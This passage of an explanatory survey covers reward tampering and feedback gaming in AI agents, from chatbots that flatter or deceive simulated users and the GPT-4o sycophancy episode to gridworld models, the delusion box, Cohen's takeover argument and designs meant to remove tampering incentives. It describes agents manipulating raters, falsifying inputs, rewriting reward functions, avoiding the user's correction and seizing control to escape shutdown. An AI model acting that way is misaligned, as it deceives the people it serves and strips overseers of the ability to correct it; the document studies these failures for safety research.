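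The artificial settings favoured manipulation, because the booking tool always failed and risky choices reliably led to pleasant experiences. Williams and colleagues present the results as evidence that such behaviour can emerge, not as an estimate of how common it would be. They also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater and can learn only tricks that work on average. Some such tricks do work, as in a 2024 study they cite by Wen and colleagues, where RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

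A less extreme case affected real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

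Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users went well and OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the case does show that users' approval is a poor check on a model trained partly on that approval.

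### When an agent can rig what it learns

A model that learns from people while acting on what it has learned may be able to steer the lesson. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, give a precise condition under which this is impossible. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each possible reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment μ, satisfies

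P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

for every history, where the sum runs over the possible environments. In other words, the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change them.

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent plans to do, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence some unriggable ones.

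The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child will receive a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

| What the parents would answer | What choosing a parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child doesn't know what | Nothing, because either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
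| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The odds stay even, but the choice decides the career if the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | It lets the child choose its own reward function | Riggable |

In the third case, a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lowered the reward by 1 point whichever career resulted, because 9 is still more than 1. But under either career's reward function, asking the father would have been better by a point. The child accepts this loss in order to end up with the easier reward function.

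An agent can also rig a learning process by avoiding feedback. Armstrong and colleagues simulated an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" if asked. As long as it asked neither, the learning process treated "doctor" and "banker" as equally likely. The agent therefore went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own reckoning (half of the 10 for the money, minus a 0.1 penalty for moving), but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

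An agent can exploit an unriggable process too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. White's victory still has an even chance of being the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

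Preference training is riggable by this definition, because the fitted reward function depends on which answers the model writes. Although the raters' standards were the same in both cases, Hahm and colleagues' reward model favoured the keyword "AI" when it was correlated with answer quality, but their comparisons provided no basis for this preference when the two were unrelated.

A model won't necessarily learn to rig a riggable process. The agents in these examples plan ahead and know how their actions will affect the reward function. In ordinary RLHF, the updates reward the model for its scores under the current reward model, not for its influence on the next one.

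Uninfluenceable learning also has the drawback that developers would have to define a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues think this is necessary because a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. One design they propose, which resembles the counterfactual oracle, uses the reward function that people would have supplied if the agent had followed some fixed default policy.

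### Where persuasion becomes tampering

Williams and colleagues call what their chatbots did "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting effects on users, such as changes in their preferences or values, though they concede that either description fits the mathematics. In their view, a user who rewards flattery is a flawed reward function, and a flattering chatbot exploits the flaw without changing it.

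Flattery is arguably a form of tampering. A rating is supposed to measure how good an answer is, so a compliment that raises the rating of an otherwise identical answer interferes with the measurement by influencing the rater. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, this is tampering if the developers assumed that compliments would not affect ratings.

This argument is too broad, however, because exploiting any weakness in a rater would then count as tampering, even a preference for long answers. Influence on the rater can't be the criterion for tampering either, because a clear and correct explanation also changes the rater's mind, and developers want the model to learn to give such explanations.

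A more useful test is what would correct the rating. Flattery is best treated as gaming, because a second rater who reads the conversation but isn't being flattered can mark it down. The false booking is closer to input tampering. The user's standards were sound, but the chatbot gave them false information, and showing them the failed tool call would correct the rating.

The advice setting is harder to classify. The patient skipped the drug and felt better that day, so the rating was accurate about an experience the chatbot had helped to cause. Rating the advice months later might correct it. But if long exposure to a chatbot changed what a user wanted, the user would apply the altered standard even in a later rating. Changing what users want in this way is feedback tampering, and flattery could become part of it if it had this effect over time. None of these experiments tested for it, because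 the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the users were simulated.

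## Why a planning agent may change its reward function or the data it reads

In reinforcement learning, the weight update can only reinforce tampering that a model has already tried. A planning agent, however, predicts where each course of action would lead, adds up the rewards it expects and chooses the course with the highest total. It can therefore tamper for the first time because it has worked out that tampering would bring the most reward, just as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example worked out which parent to ask.

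Most of this work uses mathematical models of ideal planners, not trained networks. The models can show when tampering would be the best plan, but not whether training produces agents that plan for reward at all, which Turner and Cotra disagreed about.

### Markov decision processes and causal influence diagrams

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state S_t and the agent picks an action A_t. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns a number R_t to each state S_t, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers.

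What the state includes depends on the agent's job. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. For an agent that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the whole physical universe as the state, which includes the computer that calculates the reward. Yet in the standard model, the reward function is a fixed rule that no action can change.

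Causal influence diagrams show what an agent's action can affect. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the variable when it decides. A solid arrow means that one variable may directly affect another, not just that the two are correlated. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rain and slippery pavements, where a statistician can describe the same data with the arrow pointing either way, but making a pavement slippery won't make it rain.

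An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward the agent observes. In a diagram, such a goal requires a chain of arrows, all pointing the same way, from one of the agent's decisions through the event to a reward.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable can affect another. Suppose a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state. The diagram still has a path from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, but the agent has nothing to gain from tampering. Proving that an incentive exists requires the actual probabilities and rewards. Ruling one out depends on having drawn the diagram correctly, since every missing arrow is an assumption about the world. For example, an engineer who draws no arrow from a network's activity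 to its stored labels has assumed that the activity won't change those labels through Rowhammer.

A second rule is that if a variable can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has no reason to change the weather forecast to sunshine, but does have a reason to make it more accurate.

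### A reward function that actions can change

To model tampering, Everitt and colleagues put the reward function inside the world. They describe it by a set of parameters, Θ, which can change over time, and define two rewards:

observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

Θ_t stands for the implemented reward function at time t, and Θ* for the one the designers intended. A third expression gives the probability of each possible next version of the implemented function:

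P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t)

Θ* appears here because a user may correct the reward function, and the correction depends on what the user wants. A_t appears because the agent's actions may also change the function or determine whether the user can correct it.

The agent's first action can raise a later reward in two ways. It can change the world (A_1 → S_2 → R_2), for instance by doing the task, or it can change how the reward function scores the world (A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2). The user benefits from the first and hardly ever from the second. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of observed rewards, and a reward counts the same in that sum whichever way it was produced.

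### Rocks and diamonds

A small gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles, gives these symbols definite values. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want it to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each step it observes the reward

R_t = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Three tiles can change the parameters. Stepping on the Θ_diamond or Θ_rock tile switches that parameter between −1 and +1. The third tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designers mistakenly start with a reward function that rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. They assume that the agent won't avoid the user or step on the two parameter tiles.

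The map has one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the agent observes these rewards at each step:

| In the goal area | Starting values (diamond −1, rock +1) | After the user's correction (diamond +1, rock −1) | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The diamond and both rocks | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An agent that leaves the parameters alone can earn at most 2 per step under the starting values and at most 1 after the correction. Setting both parameters to +1 raises the maximum to 3, so the best plan for an ordinary agent is to do that and collect everything. By the intended standard (the middle column of numbers), this result is worth −1, less than if the agent had done nothing.

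From the starting values, the agent only has to step on the diamond tile once to tamper with its reward function. If it has already visited the user, it can step on the rock tile instead, which undoes the half of the correction that would reduce its reward. Correcting the reward function once therefore does not protect against an agent that can edit it afterwards. Everitt and colleagues also put modified planners in this world, some of which do not use the tiles.

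In the example, tampering is easy to find and the agent plans perfectly. Everitt and colleagues say that such incentives matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but they don't assume that acting on them requires sophisticated causal reasoning. Their model covers agents that learn while in use. They expect many of the results to apply in some form to agents that gather data first and learn from it later, but they haven't worked this out.

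### Changing the data instead

Input tampering gives the reward function false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine, for example, a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

To model this, they assume that neither the agent nor the reward function sees the state directly. Both receive an observation

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

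where Θ^O describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation is normal, since a robot's view changes whenever it turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended. The chain to look for is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2.

The restriction to features that matter for the task is important because a camera with a photograph taped over its lens still shows whatever is in front of it. Its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed, but a diamond in the image no longer means that there is a diamond in the room.

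In this version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the agent's view, which stays in the same position in that view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

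Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming because the reward program runs as written but receives false data. Unlike other gaming, it can make even a correct reward function give the wrong reward.

An agent has less incentive to falsify an observation that it shares with the reward function. The agent needs its camera to find its way, so putting a picture over the lens may reduce its future reward. In the diagram, this is the path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and keep a clear view. But sharing a camera helps little when the agent has nothing left to look for, such as when it has already reached the goal area and its view is full of fake diamonds.

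### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an earlier model in which the agent has complete control over its inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and at first passes every observation through unchanged. As part of each action, the agent writes a small program for the box, which can turn any observation into any other.

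The agents in this model are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every world a computer program could describe and gives simpler programs more weight. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to ask what a perfect planner would do. According to the forum entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

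Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. It programs the box to report 1 every time.
- The goal-seeking agent wants to observe a particular result as soon as possible. It uses the box if faking the result is quicker than achieving it.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
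- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to learn as much as it can about its world. It avoids regular use of the box, because output that it programmed itself can't tell it anything about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r the average reward it expects if it ignores a box that is there. Using the box earns more than P, because it pays 1 if the box exists. Ignoring the box earns less than P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

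P > 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens at a probability of about 67%. If the agent already earns 0.9, it has less to gain, so this may not happen until the probability reaches about 91%.

The reinforcement-learning agent can also tamper with its reward without blinding itself, because the reward is a separate part of its observation. It can rewrite that part and leave the rest intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves by replacing what they see. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour to drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and learn about the world.

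An agent that can give itself the maximum reward can still lose reward if the world changes its code. In one special case, the only alternative to the agent's original program is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent receives 1 at every step for as long as its program survives. Maximising reward is then equivalent to preserving its code, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one built only to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that this holds more widely, but they argue for most of their conclusions informally rather than proving them.

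### A number read by a camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to learn about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask why an agent whose rewards had always tracked the intended goal would start to tamper with them.

Their example supposes that people have a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the problem of choosing the right goal. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn for itself what makes the reward rise. In the interview Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses it could form:

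- The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Both hypotheses fit all the agent's past data, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then follow the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment could support it, because the reward does come from the camera. People can't convince the agent of it by sending a different signal either, since that signal would also reach the agent through a physical channel.

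Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, it can still raise the number by improving the world, but controlling what the camera sees is more reliable. Putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera is a poor long-term plan on its own, because people would object and switch the agent off. Cohen argues that the best plan would be to control anything that could ever interfere with the camera. An agent that doesn't count energy use against a plan would still work to raise the probability of permanent maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as a competition for resources that would leave people without the energy to grow food.

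### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He accepts that most of them could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where Cohen thinks it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can do well |
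| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Agents designed to be pessimistic about the unknown, or kept close to human behaviour |
| 3. It isn't strongly biased towards the distal hypothesis from the start | Agents that have only ever dealt with a closed world, such as chess |
| 4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Agents that care only about the next few rewards, or that have stopped learning |
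| 5. With enough kinds of action available, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Almost nowhere, unless AI never becomes that capable |

A simple calculation shows how the second, third and fourth work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and controlling the camera's view would earn 1.0 if the proximal hypothesis is true. The agent gives that hypothesis a probability ε, a test costs c in lost reward, and T steps remain. Testing is worthwhile if

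0.4 · ε · T > c

If ε is 1% and c is 1, the agent should run the test when more than 250 steps remain. If it cares about only the next five rewards, the expected gain is 0.02 and the test isn't worth running. If ε is one in a billion, more than 2.5 billion steps must remain. The calculation assumes that the agent could seize control once it knew the answer, and the last two assumptions are meant to ensure this.

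Cohen expects ε to be tiny for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the winner. It is also hard to see how the program could test the difference by moving pawns. But an agent that does economically useful work among people needs to know about cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to what it already believes.

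In the essay, Cohen gives a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who ignore the argument would break at least one assumption. He says this figure is deliberately optimistic. It is low partly because one agent that satisfies all six assumptions would be enough for disaster.

The first four assumptions support the fairly modest conclusion that a capable agent would find out where its reward comes from. The conclusion that it would then take over the world depends on the last two and is much less secure. One commenter on the essay could follow the argument as far as intervention in the reward but didn't see how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. Cohen doubts that the conclusion holds for agents only somewhat more capable than today's, because people would shut down an agent that tampered without first making itself impossible to stop.

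### Objections and replies

Cohen's interviewers asked whether developers could teach the agent to reject false numbers by holding them up on sheets of paper during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answered that the agent could still believe a slightly longer version of the proximal hypothesis, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Enough such cases might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent would dismiss it from the start, and Cohen thought this worth investigating.

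They also suggested that an agent clever enough to take over the world would find it easier to edit its own memory. Cohen agreed that it might do so, but said it would still have a reason to seize control. The agent would expect people to notice and shut it down, so it would need to protect the edited memory.

Cohen also did not think that other AI systems would be reliable guards. If those systems also plan for long-term reward, the most capable agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. Developers could instead reward one agent for thwarting another, but Cohen expected the balance between them to collapse as soon as either gained an advantage.

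Other critics doubt that a capable agent would pursue reward. Cohen's main reply concerns tasks in which the agent has to discover the goal. For example, an agent might play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use the early attempts to find out what earns points and the later ones to earn them. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward, and argues that an agent that has found the strategy useful in one place would consider it elsewhere. The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue a score it observes, but not that it would tamper with the score, because a player can try hard to earn points without wanting to change how they are recorded.

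A commenter on the essay illustrated Turner's point about the button with a monk who refuses narcotics, however rewarding they would feel, because they would change his goals. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter as long as it is trying to maximise reward, just as we don't need to know why Edward Snowden wants to enter the White House to predict what would happen if he tried. This doesn't answer the objection, because the monk isn't trying to maximise that reward. But the commenter added that an agent like the monk might still seize control of its reward process to stop training from changing its goals.

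de Font Reaulx offers a different reason why an agent might not tamper. On this view, reward is evidence about what is valuable, in the way that an image on the retina is evidence about a distant object. A reward that the agent manufactured would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and the agent could discount it once it knew the source. This would work for an agent that already takes its rewards to be about something beyond the signal. Cohen and colleagues' agent has to learn from the signal what its goal is, and the signal can't tell it that the number on the paper doesn't count. The disagreement therefore turns on whether something other than reward, such as the agent's design or its earlier training, can fix what the reward is evidence of.

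Cohen also disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about which kind of tampering to worry about. Cohen's essay calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to model that function as something its actions could change, so it won't plan to change it. This holds for an agent whose designers keep the reward function out of its predictions, but the ordinary agent in the gridworld predicts the rewards it will actually observe, which depend on the parameter tiles. To raise those rewards, it will change the program, the wire or the view from the camera, whichever it expects to produce the most reward.

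## Planning designs that remove the reason to tamper

An agent that maximises the rewards it expects to observe will tamper whenever doing so increases those rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the prospect of tampering later gives such an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and deceive people. Developers could isolate or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. They therefore study designs that change what the agent maximises instead of blocking its access to the reward process.

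### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace the first design to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on hypothetical programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that scores outcomes. Schmidhuber had the program judge every imagined future by the scoring rule it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, an ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

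R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

while a current-reward agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

In the first sum, a plan can raise the total by changing a later Θ. The second sum uses only Θ_k, which is already fixed when the agent chooses. This removes the path from the agent's action through the next reward function to the next reward (A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2). The agent needs a model of the world to predict future states, and it must be able to evaluate the reward function on any predicted state.

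In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the ordinary agent's best plan was to set both parameters to +1 and collect everything, for an observed reward of 3 per step. The starting reward function gives only 1 per step for that outcome, because it penalises the diamond, and 2 for collecting just the rocks. A current-reward agent therefore has no reason to use the parameter tiles. The starting function is wrong, however, and the agent's later behaviour depends on how it treats future changes to its own aims.

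One version of the agent predicts that if it visits the user, the user will correct the reward function, and from then on it will fetch the diamond and keep the rocks out. Under its current reward function, that future is worth −1 per step, while gathering rocks undisturbed is worth 2. So the agent avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. The design removes one path from the agent's action to the reward but leaves another, in which the action affects the next reward function and, through it, the agent's later actions. Because of this second path, the agent gains by keeping its reward function as it is.

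The monk in the earlier example, who refuses narcotics because they would change his goals, reasons in the same way. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves more generally that an agent never chooses to replace its utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes) if it uses its present one to evaluate changes to itself. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in the environment can read or write its program, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. This is reassuring if the initial utility function is right, but the agent would also keep a wrong one.

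The other version ignores future changes to its aim. It plans as if it would choose all its later actions using today's reward function. This assumption is false, since its later actions will follow whatever function is then in force, but it removes any reason to protect or change the function. In the gridworld, the agent sets out for the rocks. The user's tile lies on its direct route and it has no reason to avoid it, so the user corrects the agent, which then gathers the diamond.

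The agent accepts correction here without seeking it. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have had no reason to go there and would have gathered rocks. It would also accept a bad change as readily as a good one. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that ignores changes can behave inconsistently, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later dragging them out.

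### Three assumptions about the reward function

These conclusions hold only if certain arrows are missing from the causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues state the missing arrows as three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | A business partner inspects the agent's reward function before deciding whether to cooperate |
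| State-based | The reward depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed | A developer adds a bonus for every reward update that the agent installs |
| Uninformative | The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop | A shopkeeper who has seen the weather forecast raises the reward for stocking umbrellas |

In the first case, the agent could gain by rewriting its reward function to look cooperative, even if it judges the result by its old function. In the second, the bonus rewards the agent for having its function changed. In the third, an agent that foresees changes to its aims might tamper with its function just to see how the shopkeeper reacts, because the reaction would reveal something about the weather. The agent that ignores such changes doesn't need the third assumption, because it plans as if it would never see its later reward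 functions.

The privacy assumption is least plausible when the reward function is a person's preferences. A user's tastes determine how they rate a recommender system, but also what they read, buy and tell their friends. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such cases by letting the AI's actions change a person's preferences, which then affect what happens next. They then examine scoring everything by the person's initial preferences, an objective that closely resembles current-reward optimisation.

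In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this at −100 per step beforehand and +100 afterwards. If the AI is judged by Bob's initial preferences, it should leave him alone if he starts out sceptical. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the AI should keep him one and make him one again if he ever recovers, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

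In a second example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates it and rates his life at −10 per step. The AI had no incentive to change Derek's preferences, but it changed them by giving him what he had asked for. An objective that only removes the incentive to tamper doesn't prevent this.

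### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

Neither version of the current-reward agent seeks out useful corrections. An agent that knows its instructions may be wrong could do better by finding out what people want, and direct learning builds this in. The agent maximises R(S_t; Θ*), where Θ* is the reward function the designers intended. It never observes Θ*, but it learns about it from data that people provide, using Bayes' rule:

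P(Θ* | data) ∝ P(Θ*) · P(data | Θ*, the agent's actions)

By definition, no action can change Θ*, so the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent can still influence the data, but under assumptions like the three above, the data affect its reward only by informing its later actions. Its only reason to influence the data is therefore to make them more informative.

In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user first and then gathers the diamond. Suppose it initially thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and not rocks, or rocks and not diamonds. Whatever it collects without asking has an expected value of 0 per step, because the two possibilities cancel out. If it asks, it gets 1 per step in the first case and 2 in the second, or 1.5 on average. A forged message would gain it nothing, because it wouldn't rely on a source it considers untrustworthy.

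The design is still dangerous because, by the same arithmetic, the answer is worth 150 over 100 steps, and the agent would accept any penalty below that to get it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The design prevents this only if the agent already believes that the user's intended reward function counts it as very bad.

The other weakness is the likelihood, P(data | Θ*, the agent's actions), which describes how people behave if they want a given thing. The agent never sees Θ*, so it can't learn the likelihood by comparing data with the truth, and the designers have to supply it. Suppose they assume that users state their real preference 90% of the time. An agent that starts at 50% and hears "diamonds" becomes 90% confident that the user wants diamonds. If it got this answer by wearing the user down until they agreed to anything, its confidence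 should have stayed at 50%, but with a likelihood written only for cooperative users, it rises to 90% anyway. A bad likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a correction that it should have accepted.

A direct learner has to include, in each imagined future, what it would learn along the way, which takes a lot of computation. A programmer might instead have the agent score imagined futures with its best guess at Θ* from the data so far. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces the current-reward agent that ignores changes to its aim, which has no reason to ask anyone questions.

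### The reward function that would have resulted

With counterfactual reward, the agent maximises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy instead of the one it chooses. This design doesn't require anyone to write a likelihood by hand.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't change what was written, but an agent told to maximise whatever will be written there in an hour can write it itself. A third agent is told to maximise what would have been written there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write a message, but that message gives no information about what people would have written without the agent. This makes the learning process uninfluenceable in the sense defined earlier, because the right reward function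 depends only on facts about the world.

In the rocks and diamonds world, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that the user would then have set the reward function to favour diamonds. It therefore gathers the diamond, and may not need to visit the user first.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in their simulation of the child who asks a parent which career to follow. The fixed policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward.

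| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Visits the mother to get the answer, then fetches the money: 9.5 | Fetches the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Avoids asking and takes the money: −0.1 | Fetches the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

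The counterfactual learner does best each time, partly because the fixed policy also supplied the standard of comparison. In a real application, someone has to choose that policy, and the reward function will be poor if they choose badly.

The agent also needs a correct causal model. It can learn how people set reward functions by watching them do it, because reward functions, unlike Θ*, are observable. But what it learns applies to the imagined world only if people would follow the same rules there. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose it breaks a vase on the way to the diamond, and the user then adds a penalty for breakages. Under the safe policy, it would have gone to the user and stayed there, the vase would have survived, and the user wouldn't have added the penalty, so the agent can disregard it.

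Carroll and colleagues examine the corresponding objective for human preferences, which scores outcomes by what a person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This avoids locking in the person's initial preferences. But it doesn't support helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, and it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. Each of the eight objectives they compare, including this one, can either encourage unwanted influence or become so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

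Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. An agent could learn its reward by one of these two methods but ignore any future change to the learning method when it plans. It would then seek out information about its task, and if the learning went wrong, people could replace the method with one that always returns the current reward function.

### Histories and beliefs against false inputs

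These designs do not stop an agent from feeding false information to a reward function it has left intact. In the second gridworld, the agent covers its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. This false input misleads the current reward function as easily as it would a later one.

One design lets the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done, R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t), instead of only the latest observation. The agent can still influence the reward by falsifying its observations, but the reward program now also receives the actions that falsified them and can withhold reward. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops, which is the best honest solution. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed rule for acting would reliably complete the task. They concede that this result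 has little practical value, because a designer who could write down the right actions could simply program them. The hope is that a reward program could detect suspicious histories without prescribing a single correct one. This design can't protect the reward program from being replaced, because the original no longer computes the reward once another is running.

Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Hibbard's example is an owner whose dogs are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner still cares how the dogs are, judges their happiness by a mental model supported by past observations, and wouldn't be satisfied by a film of happy dogs.

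In the simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains a single bit, which stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. It normally sees the bit, but it can switch on a delusion box and choose what it sees.

- If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.
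- If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5.

The agent therefore leaves the box off. This works because its model separates the bit from its view of the bit, and the score depends on the bit. If the score depended on the view, the agent could choose each view to match its last prediction and score 1 every time.

Designers have to tie the score to the right part of a model that the agent hasn't yet learned when they write the program. Hibbard proposes to give the agent a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and match it to something in the model once the agent has learned one. The match may fail, and designers who know nothing about the environment can't write such a description. Hibbard also notes an exception. In a world without randomness, an agent that has learned the rules no longer needs to observe, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. He acknowledges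 that two examples don't prove that every agent of this type behaves well. A later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), restates the method and stresses that the score must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model depends on it too.

Everitt and colleagues add that the reward program must be able to read the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the world is in the first of two possible states. Its model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and, after retraining, store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first format would then reward the opposite of what it should. An agent that foresees this may resist improvements to its own model. An agent that ignores future changes to its model won't resist them, but someone still has to update the reward program to match the new format. In a large neural network, the beliefs are patterns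 of activity that researchers can only partly interpret, so an agent could end up in a state that the program misreads as success.

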